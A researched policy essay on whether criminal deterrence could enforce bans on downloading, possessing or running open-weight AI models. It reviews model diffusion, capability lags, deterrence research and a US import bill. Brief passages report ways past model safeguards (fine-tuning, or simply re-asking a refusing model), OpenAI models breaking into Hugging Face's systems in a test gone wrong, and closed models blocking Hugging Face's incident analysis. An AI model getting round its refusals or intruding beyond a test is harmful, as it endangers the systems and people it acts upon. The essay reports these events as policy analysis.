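# Whether deterrence can enforce bans on possessing and running open-weight AI models

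## Open-weight models and what a ban could prohibit

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, stored in files, that a trained model computes with. Most people use AI through a chatbot whose maker keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. Users can run an open-weight model without the maker's involvement. Some lawmakers and commentators want to make it a crime to download, keep or run open-weight models that a government judges dangerous, because such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Others reply that no police force could enforce such a ban against people with a copy on a home computer.

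Much of the dispute over banning open-weight models is about deterrence, the prevention of an act by the threat of punishment. Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades in settings unrelated to AI. Whether their findings apply to open-weight models depends on how people get the model files, what they can do with them, and who can see this happening.

### From the developer to a home computer

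A developer trains a model by running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. In the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) contrasts this costly process with the much cheaper one of customising a model that someone else has trained.

Most developers publish through a hosting platform, a website that stores model files and lets people download them. The main one, Hugging Face, had 13 million users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). By December 2026 it held more than three million public models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Downloading a model takes little skill. The page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the flagship model of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives two short commands. The first installs a free program,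 and the second downloads the weights and starts the model.

Anyone who has the files can also change them. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples. Quantization means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. People also remove some of the weights, which is called pruning, or merge several models into one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. By Hugging Face's figures, independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, so a good part of what people run is a copy that someone else has altered.

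Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals depend on the weights, and further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers did this for a few hundred dollars of computing or less. Sometimes no further training is needed. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model refused a few tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

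A company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, cut off those who abuse it, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, as Toh and Jain point out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open weights have "no undo button". Removing the files from Hugging Face does not delete the copies people already have, and a developer can bypass such platforms from the start. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. Licence terms give the developer little of this control back. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

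A developer must exercise whatever control it has over a model before releasing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) bases a scheme for testing models on this point. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it meant to publish the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, a fairly small drop for a deliberate effort.

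Most people who want open-weight models have ordinary reasons. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, a researcher can study its internal workings, and a business can build on it knowing that no supplier will alter or retire it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. In the report's survey, 79% of developers used open models. A broadly defined ban would make a great many of them suspects.

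### How strong the models are, and what they need

At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, and the best closed model on public sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

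Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its own general index since January 2026. For cyberattack skills, which matter more to a ban, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. AISI measured four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

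So a government that bans an open-weight model will usually be banning abilities that closed models had several months earlier, though under supervision. Those abilities are already considerable. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help without the safeguards.

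Hardware is the other limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 1.4 terabytes when rounded to 4 bits, according to the technology writer 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. Holding the smaller version would take 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026 and which broke Hugging Face's record for early popularity, has 27 billion weights. By the same calculation, they take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a single good gaming card, with a little room left for the computation.

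The small models are weaker. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best model that could run on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that could run on one server scored ten points below. For scale, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists GLM-5.3 at 48.6 on that index. But small models improve quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware reach the level of the best AI of the day within a year or less. If that pace has held, the need for expensive machines only delays home use of a given ability by about a year.

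### Six acts a law could prohibit

"Banning open-weight models" could mean at least six things, which differ enormously in how many people they would affect. Nobody keeps a register of these groups, so the counts below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Act | Who would face prosecution | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers, and people who upload altered copies | A few hundred organisations; with altered copies, probably tens of thousands of uploaders |
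| Hosting the files | Hosting platforms | A handful of large ones |
| Offering the model as a service | Companies that run it for paying customers | Dozens, perhaps a few hundred |
| Downloading | Individuals, firms, universities | Up to hundreds of thousands for one popular model; millions for all |
| Possessing | Anyone with a copy, including one from before the ban | Probably millions for all models |
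| Running it locally | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Probably millions for small models; thousands of organisations at most for the largest |

The figure for publishers comes from Interconnects' catalogue, which covered 817 notable open models from 270 organisations in September 2026. Altered copies add many more models. People have derived more than 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网. Many of the important publishers would also be beyond the reach of prosecutors in Washington or London. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

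There are few platforms and service companies because larger firms have an advantage in both businesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one service company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Firms like these are chokepoints because many users depend on them and the law can reach them. A law against offering a model as a service would most restrict the use of very large models like Kimi, which hardly anyone can run at home.

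The numbers are much larger for downloads. Interconnects recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 soon after its release. The number of users may be lower, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly, as Hugging Face warns, or higher, since one download may serve a whole company. The number of people affected by a ban would also depend heavily on which model sizes it covered. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. A ban on only the largest models would leave nearly all users unaffected. It would also miss some of the harm, since people make child abuse images with models of well under ten billion weights, as NTIA notes in *Policy Approaches*.

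The possible restrictions NTIA listed were bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on access to hosted models. All of these govern suppliers or firms. A possession offence instead makes it a crime for a person to have a thing, as with drugs, some weapons and child abuse images. The prosecutor generally has to prove that the defendant knowingly had it, but not that anyone was harmed or that the defendant planned harm.

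### Who can see it happening

Any investigator can see which models a hosting platform or service company offers by reading its catalogue. Service companies also keep accounts and payment records. A download usually leaves an entry in the platform's logs, although police may need a court order, possibly from a foreign court, to see it.

Possession leaves no such trail. The compressed Qwen model takes up less space than many video games and fits on a cheap memory stick, which one person can hand to another without using any platform. Local use, meaning use on hardware the user controls, is just as hard to detect, because no provider receives the requests and, from outside the house, a graphics card answering questions looks much like one running a game. In practice, police would mostly find forbidden models on computers they had seized, usually on suspicion of something else.

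Investigators would then have to show that the file was a forbidden model. They often recognise illegal files by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. Quantization or fine-tuning changes the contents, so an altered copy no longer matches. Experts can often establish a model's ancestry by other means, but they need the file to do so.

The largest models are a partial exception. NTIA expected large or heavily used models to run more often in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. Someone who rents machines to run Kimi K3.1 Pro has an account with a cloud company and pays a noticeable bill, even if the company never looks at the requests. This may not help for long if Epoch AI's estimate of a year or less is right, because a model that needs a data centre now may have an equal that fits on a gaming card by the end of 2027.

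### Having a model and harming someone with it

Most of the acts that worry legislators are already crimes, whatever tool the offender uses. Breaking into a company's network, developing a biological weapon and making images of child abuse are illegal in both the United States and Britain. Some laws also cover preparation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who obtains a program intending to use it in an attack, and its wording does not exempt AI models.

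A possession offence would therefore add something in fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. It would let police act against someone whose intentions they suspect but cannot prove. It might also keep a capable model away from a person who would never look for one illegally but might misuse one that was easy to get. A further penalty for owning the software may do little to deter a determined attacker, who already risks years in prison for the attack itself and could turn to another model or tool. The offence would also apply in full to researchers and hobbyists who intend no harm. The case for a possession ban depends on how much misuse it would prevent beyond what existing law already prevents.

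## What research has found about certainty and severity of punishment

Decades of research suggest that making long sentences longer deters few people. A government that wants a ban to deter people can raise the severity of the punishment or its certainty, which is the chance that police catch an offender and a court then punishes them. Raising severity is much cheaper, at least until the prisons fill, because legislators only have to amend a statute, while raising certainty takes more officers, investigators and time.

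### Becker's model of the choice to offend

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that criminals choose much as everyone else does, by comparing what they stand to gain and lose. A person offends when

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y) > U₀

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offence is worth to the person, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, U is the satisfaction the person gets from a given amount, and U₀ is the satisfaction from staying within the law. Someone who is indifferent to risk and gains nothing by staying within the law will offend if Y is greater than p times f.

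*Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) compares the price of parking with the expected fine for not paying. Parking costs 3 euros, the fine is 20 euros, and inspectors catch one in ten drivers who don't pay. The expected fine is 2 euros, so a driver who cares only about money doesn't pay. Doubling either the fine or the number of inspections would raise the expected fine to 4 euros and make paying cheaper.

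Becker concluded that if only the product of p and f matters, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment, and get the same amount of crime with a smaller police budget. By this logic, the cheapest policy is to catch almost no offenders and punish the few who are caught extremely harshly. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, show that the conclusion gets stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a long sentence then deters them more than a proportionally larger chance of a short one.

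Becker knew that people with experience of the courts believed the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In Becker's basic model, this can only be true if offenders like taking risks. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, so increasing the punishment can lower the chance of conviction.

### Two tenfold increases

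Severity and certainty might also differ for other reasons, and a hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose breaking a law is worth $3,000 to someone who would pay $50,000 to avoid a year in prison. Police catch 1% of offenders, who each spend a year in prison. The expected cost of offending is $500, so the person offends. The government can lengthen the sentence to ten years or catch 10% of offenders. In theory, either change raises the expected cost to $5,000 and the person stops.

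| Policy | Expected cost on paper | With later years discounted | With the cost of arrest added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year in prison, 1% chance | $500 | $500 | $700 |
| Ten years in prison, 1% chance | $5,000 | $2,230 | $2,430 |
| One year in prison, 10% chance | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |

People generally care less about the distant future than about next month, so Becker treated the cost of prison as a discounted sum. In the middle column, each further year in prison counts 20% less than the one before. Ten years then count as about four and a half, so the longer sentence no longer outweighs the $3,000 gain.

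The last column adds $20,000 for the harm an arrest does regardless of the sentence, such as the loss of a job or of the respect of friends and family. *Deterrence*, a review of the field by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, suggests that these informal harms may be far greater than the legal penalties. Catching more offenders imposes these harms on more people, while lengthening sentences does not. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that repeat offenders have already suffered much of the social harm of a criminal label. A researcher with a clean record would therefore have more to lose from an arrest for possessing a model than a career criminal would.

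Raising the certainty or severity of punishment can deter only people who have heard of the change. Their decision depends on perceived risk, which is their own estimate of the chance of being caught, and on what they believe the sentence to be. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. They may not notice if a sentence increases from one year to ten.

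### The steps from offence to sentence

The p in Becker's model is the product of several probabilities: that police catch the offender, that prosecutors then charge them, that the court convicts, and that it imposes a punishment. Suppose police catch one offender in five, prosecutors charge half of those caught, courts convict 80% of those charged, and judges send half of those convicted to prison. Then 4% of offences lead to prison. The government could double that to 8% by catching twice as many offenders or by imprisoning everyone convicted. Of these two options, only catching more offenders would also double the number arrested.

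Nagin concludes that almost all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns the chance that police catch the offender. It doesn't show that more prosecutions, more convictions or compulsory prison terms would deter people. NIJ says there is no evidence that deterrence increases with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment. This is mostly because studies are lacking, since Nagin says the research doesn't address policies that require prison after arrest. Still, it undercuts the common political argument that research on certainty supports mandatory minimum sentences.

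### What longer sentences achieved

If long sentences deter people, the effect should be visible under California's three-strikes law of 1994. Anyone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies ("strikes") faced at least 25 years to life for another felony, even a minor one. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared released prisoners who had two strikes with others who had been tried twice for strikeable crimes but convicted of a lesser offense in one of those trials. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, such as whether there is a good eyewitness, so the groups should have been similar apart from the threat they faced. Police arrested the two-strike group about 15% less often per year. Equivalent groups in Illinois and New York, which had no such law, showed no difference in arrest rates.

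This effect is small given that the expected sentence roughly quadrupled, from a little over five years to 22. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, calculates that crime fell 1.2% for every 10% added to the sentence, but he doubts even that. When he reran the analysis with the original data, the fall was largely confined to drug arrests, which were 31% lower. Arrests for the serious crimes in the FBI's main index were only 0.3% lower, although the margin of error was wide. The two-strike group also averaged fewer earlier arrests than the comparison group (7.6 against 8.5), so its members may have been somewhat less criminal from the start.

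Very long sentences may also have caused harm. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, compared states over time and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They attribute this to a few criminals who, facing life in prison, killed victims and witnesses to avoid identification. A comparison of states can't establish the motive for a killing, and states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, if the sentence for a lesser crime approaches the sentence for murder, an offender has little legal incentive to stop at the lesser crime.

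Florida provides a cleaner test, because courts there treat people as adults from their 18th birthday and punish them more heavily. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed 64,073 people whose first arrest came before they turned 17. If heavier sentences deterred them, arrests for serious crimes should have dropped abruptly at 18. Nagin reports that the drop was tiny and far from statistically significant. A study by Randi Hjalmarsson suggests that teenagers do know the punishment gets heavier. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adult age in their state, but the crimes they admitted to showed no convincing change.

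Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult and juvenile homicide arrests in the city, and compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends before the program. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

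Some evidence suggests that the threat of a longer sentence does deter crime. In August 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Each suspended month cut the chance of returning to prison over the next seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%, so a suspended year cut it by about a sixth. Prisoners with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison, which could have affected their behaviour, but Roodman's best guess is that deterrence accounts for much of the result. He points out that each of them faced a personal threat, which is much harder to overlook than a new statute.

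Nagin attributes the overall pattern to diminishing returns. Short sentences can deter, but adding years to a sentence that is already long adds little deterrence. This limits what the research implies for possession of AI models, because a new offence would start from no penalty, and the weak effect of a twentieth year in prison is poor evidence about the effect of the first month.

### Swift punishment for people under supervision

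Threatening people with jail made them more likely to pay court debts in an experiment in New Jersey. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski studied 198 people on probation who owed money to the courts and could afford to pay, and randomly chose some to receive a notice threatening jail for breaking the terms of their probation. Eventually, 39% of those who got only the notice paid in full, compared with 13% of those on ordinary probation. A third group got the notice along with community service and help finding work, and did no better than the notice-only group, with 34% paying in full.

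The probation office knew from its own accounts who hadn't paid, so it didn't need to catch anyone. The notice made the steps after detection look more likely, and the evidence that certainty deters is weakest for those steps. People do seem to respond to the chance of punishment after detection if detection is already assured and the threat is addressed to them by name.

Swiftness, or how soon punishment follows an offence, has received less study. Nagin points out that even its theoretical effect is unclear, because people prefer to pay a fine later but might want to get a jail term over with. The best-known test is HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii. Probationers phoned a hotline every morning to find out whether they had to take a drug test that day, and a failed test led to a short stay in jail, usually within days. In a randomised trial, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive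 after a year, against 46% under ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, 21% of probationers were arrested again, against 47% under ordinary probation.

Other places then copied the programme with much less success. Across sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, the share of people with a new arrest fell only from 44% to 40%. In Delaware it was 53% under the new regime and 56% under the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roodman found no agreement among the researchers about why the programme worked less well outside Hawaii. Even the success in Hawaii depended on the power to demand a urine sample at a few hours' notice, and police have no comparable power to inspect the contents of most people's computers.

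### More police, and where the crime went

Early estimates of how punishment affects crime deserve little weight. Entorf describes a survey of 20 early studies of certainty in which a 10% rise in the probability of punishment typically went with 7% less crime, and a 10% rise in severity with 4% less. But crime also affects punishment, since a wave of burglaries can overwhelm the police and lower the share they solve. Durlauf and Nagin add that researchers often measured certainty as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes, so a state that failed to record many of its crimes would seem to have both less crime and more certain punishment, even if punishment had no effect.

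Better evidence comes from sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok used the colour-coded terror alerts that the US government issued after the September 11 attacks. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the alert level in Washington, DC, rose from yellow to orange and fell back four times, and by some accounts police presence around the National Mall rose by half each time. Crime there fell by a statistically significant amount during the orange alerts.

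In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Nagin recounts that robbery then rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Presumably, patrols had been deterring street criminals but had never watched people tempted by fraud. Possessing a file on a computer looks more like fraud in this respect.

Police get the most from extra patrols by concentrating them. Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that 3% of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd then randomly chose some of these "hot spots" to receive about twice the usual level of patrol, and calls about crime were 6–13% lower there than in the other hot spots. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions.

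Enforcement may displace a banned activity to another place, tool or supplier. Braga's review found no material increase in crime in the streets immediately around the hot spots, and in some studies crime fell there too. That finding doesn't transfer easily to AI models. A robber needs suitable victims and an escape route, which the next corner may not have, while someone looking for a model file can try another website in a minute and get a file that works just as well.

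Removing offenders can also fail because others replace them. *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review by the psychologist Tom Tyler for a US defence project, gives the example of drug dealing, where a new dealer soon takes the place of one who is removed. Replacement matters more for suppliers than for users. Prosecuting one person who uploads altered models might achieve little if someone else uploads the same files the next day.

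*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economics research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of good lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Tyler ranks certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by swiftness and then severity, but adds that even certainty usually has a weak effect. He cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use.

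### What could act as a sentinel on a private computer

Nagin distinguishes between police acting as sentinels, whose presence deters someone from committing a robbery, and as apprehension agents, who catch someone who has already committed one. He thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels. For example, studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch more offenders, probably because most people call well after the crime.

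Police can deter crimes that they rarely solve, partly because the risk of being caught is much higher when an officer is nearby. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 briefing from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, reports that US police often solve fewer than 15% of property crimes. But a thief who is looking at a patrol car faces a risk close to 100%, so the thief goes home, and the crime that didn't happen doesn't appear in the statistics.

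Nagin may underestimate how much catching offenders after a crime deters crime. Arnold Ventures cites more recent studies in which DNA databases both helped police solve crimes and deterred people from committing them. Someone whose DNA is on file has reason to consider the risk of being caught before committing a crime. A lasting record can apparently have some of the deterrent effect of a visible police officer, if the person knows the record exists.

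Nobody patrols home computers, so a sentinel there would have to be something the user notices before acting and believes could lead to an arrest. The most practical candidate is a hosting platform that checks users' identity before they download a restricted model. It would work rather like the DNA database, by leaving a record that the user knows about. But it would cover only new downloads from platforms that cooperate.

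Cloud companies could play the same role for models too large to run at home. An employer's IT department could do it for office computers, and staff probably assume it already does. For a private person running a small model, the remaining option is software that searches the computer for forbidden files. The owner can usually remove such software or install a different operating system. A government would also have to put it on everybody's computer to watch a few people, and a search by file fingerprint would miss altered copies.

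Police and copyright holders have tried a cheaper substitute, on-screen warnings, on people who download pirated music or shop for denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline. A warning cannot catch anyone, so its effect depends on whether the reader believes that someone will enforce it.

### How people judge the risk

Britain's 1967 drink-driving law shows how such a belief can form and then fade. The law is a closer parallel to a possession offence than most of the sentencing research, because it made driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood a crime whether or not the driver caused harm. Road deaths and serious injuries dropped noticeably when it came into force that October amid heavy publicity, most of all on weekend nights, but much of the gain disappeared within a few years.

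H. Laurence Ross, who studied the episode, thought that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of being caught and then learned how low it was. According to Roodman's account of that research, police in 1970 gave one breath test for every two million miles driven, so someone who drove 10,000 miles a year could expect a test once in 200 years. In Cheshire in 1975, a chief constable ordered breath tests after every accident and traffic offence at night, and accidents apparently fell. He continued for a month despite angry protests, and the effect soon disappeared. When Finland doubled its maximum prison term for drunk driving in 1950, accidents did not obviously fall.

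People judge the risk of being caught partly from their own experience. Someone who breaks a law 100 times, with a 1% chance of detection each time, has a 37% chance of never being caught. A person who is never caught will reasonably conclude that the risk is small, and may tell friends. Arrests raise people's estimates of the risk, but only if people hear about them. Because running a model at home is so private, people who did it would almost always find that nothing happened.

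Researchers disagree about how deterrence works when the risk of being caught is very low. Tyler cites work by Raymond Paternoster suggesting that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that is right, raising the chance of detection for home users from 0.1% to 1% would do little or nothing to deter them. But people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, and according to Mapping Ignorance, Durlauf and Nagin argue that small changes in a very low perceived risk can therefore have large effects. If so, a few widely reported arrests might deter many people.

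The British case partly fits both views, since drivers overreacted at first and later ignored a small risk. The 30% threshold seems too neat to take literally, especially as people's estimates are often far from the true figures. A safer conclusion is that publicity can make a rarely enforced law work for a while, but sustaining the effect takes actual enforcement.

People also obey laws for reasons other than fear. Tyler argues that belief in the legitimacy of the authorities affects compliance more than deterrence does, and that this belief depends largely on whether people think the authorities act fairly. If Tyler is right, a narrow ban with clear reasons behind it would work better than a broad one. Many people who run open models for ordinary purposes would presumably regard a broad ban as unfair, and the authorities would then depend more on catching people.

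### Crimes and offenders that the research barely covers

Most of this evidence comes from street crime, drugs and driving, and much of it from the United States. Results vary a good deal between offences. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) gathered 700 studies of deterrence. In Entorf's summary of the data, the results fit the theory best for speeding, tax evasion, fraud and serious theft, while the typical study of drug dealing or manslaughter found no effect. The studies don't establish whether an offence of possessing software would resemble tax evasion, where people have time to calculate and a lot to lose, or the drug trade.

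The research is also less solid than one might expect from the number of studies. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data for eight of the better studies of prison and crime. He found significant problems in seven and substantially changed his interpretation of four.

The largest gap concerns the people a ban on dangerous models is most meant to stop. Tyler writes that people usually do not join or avoid terrorism because of calculations of cost and benefit, and that traditional deterrence has not been an effective way to end it. He describes the research as complex and not well developed. A further penalty for possessing a file would do little to deter such people, but deterrence could still work on those around them, such as a friend who has a copy of the model and does not want to go to prison.

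The methods researchers use to measure deterrence also fail for rare crimes. Sherman and Weisburd could detect a fall of 6–13% because people in Minneapolis called the police thousands of times. If only a few people in a decade try to build a biological weapon, comparing cities or years could not show whether a law had stopped one of them.

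## The US bill to imprison people who import Chinese AI, and the proposals of 2026

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill under which Americans could go to prison for up to 20 years for importing Chinese AI. The bill relies on long sentences, which seem to deter few people, and does almost nothing to help investigators catch violators. When a much stronger Chinese model appeared in July 2026, the Trump administration considered its own restrictions, nearly all aimed at companies.

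### What Hawley's bill would prohibit

Senator Hawley introduced his bill nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), his office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI.

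The import ban matters most to ordinary users. The bill, archived as AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. Its definition of technology includes software, components, chips and hard drives, so it almost certainly covers R1's weights.

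Whether downloading counts as importing is less clear. The bill takes its definitions of "export" and related terms from existing export law but leaves "importation" undefined. Downloading R1 from a server in China is importing it in the ordinary sense of the word, but downloading it from a server in Virginia may not be, because whoever first copied the files to that server did the importing. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade law against importing certain "articles" didn't cover files sent over the internet. That argument would be harder to make against Hawley's bill, which explicitly mentions software. The Commerce Department would have 90 days after enactment to write regulations, which could settle the question either way.

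The import ban doesn't cover keeping a model or running it. A person who downloaded R1 during the 180 days before the ban took effect could keep using it indefinitely, and could apparently give a copy to a neighbour.

A separate clause forbids Americans to transfer information about AI research directly from a Chinese company. A prosecutor might argue that downloading weights from DeepSeek's own page counts as such a transfer. The same part of the bill bans research "in collaboration with" Chinese companies, but altering a published model at home without the developer's knowledge hardly looks like collaboration.

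### The penalties, and the missing means of detection

Press reports gave the maximum penalties as 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. These figures come from two different offences.

| | Importing Chinese AI | Joint research and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Wilful, for a crime; none, for a civil penalty | Intentional |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | None stated |
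| Largest criminal fine | $1 million | $1 million for individuals, $100 million for organisations |
| Other consequences | Civil penalties for each violation | Loss of federal contracts, grants and benefits |

The 20-year sentence comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the text of the bill, whose import clause refers to that Act's penalties. In export cases, "wilfully" generally means the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, so a hobbyist who had never heard of the ban would have a defence against the criminal charge but not against a civil penalty. The bill would also add the research offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, for which the government can deport permanent residents.

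The bill does very little to make punishment more certain. It directs the Commerce Department and the Attorney General to write regulations, and the Attorney General to coordinate with other agencies on enforcing the research ban. It doesn't require hosting platforms to record or report downloads, and provides no money for investigators. The wilfulness requirement would make convictions even harder.

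Suppose prosecutors convicted one in every 10,000 people who downloaded a Chinese model. If a different American had made each of the 410,000 early downloads of GLM-5.3, that would mean 41 convictions. Under the earlier assumptions (a year in prison is worth $50,000 to avoid, each further year counts 20% less, and an arrest does another $20,000 of harm), a 20-year sentence would give each downloader an expected cost of about $27. Doubling the sentence to 40 years would add about 30 cents, while doubling the number of convictions would add about $27. People who dread prison or overestimate rare risks would respond more strongly than these figures suggest, and most large employers would obey the law anyway.

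Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### What officials considered after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index and cost much less to use than comparable American models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) revealed, from unnamed sources, that officials had considered four measures against Chinese models the year before:

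- The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could have issued a warning to discourage companies from using the models.
- An executive order could have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
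- The Commerce Department could have used its powers over supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for this.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four measures. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and sources told Axios that momentum for a ban was growing again. None of the measures would have made it a crime for a person to keep a model at home. The Entity List formally controls what people supply to the listed company, so it's not obvious how it would stop anyone from downloading a public file, although Axios described it as effectively cutting off American access.

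Opposition came quickly. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter against restrictions, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia organised another letter two days later. According to Caixin Global (2026), the number of signatories rose within days from 25 to 132, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, called that position hard to reconcile with the restrictions Anthropic did support.

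Many of these companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and startups save money by using them. There was also a security argument against a ban. That month, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

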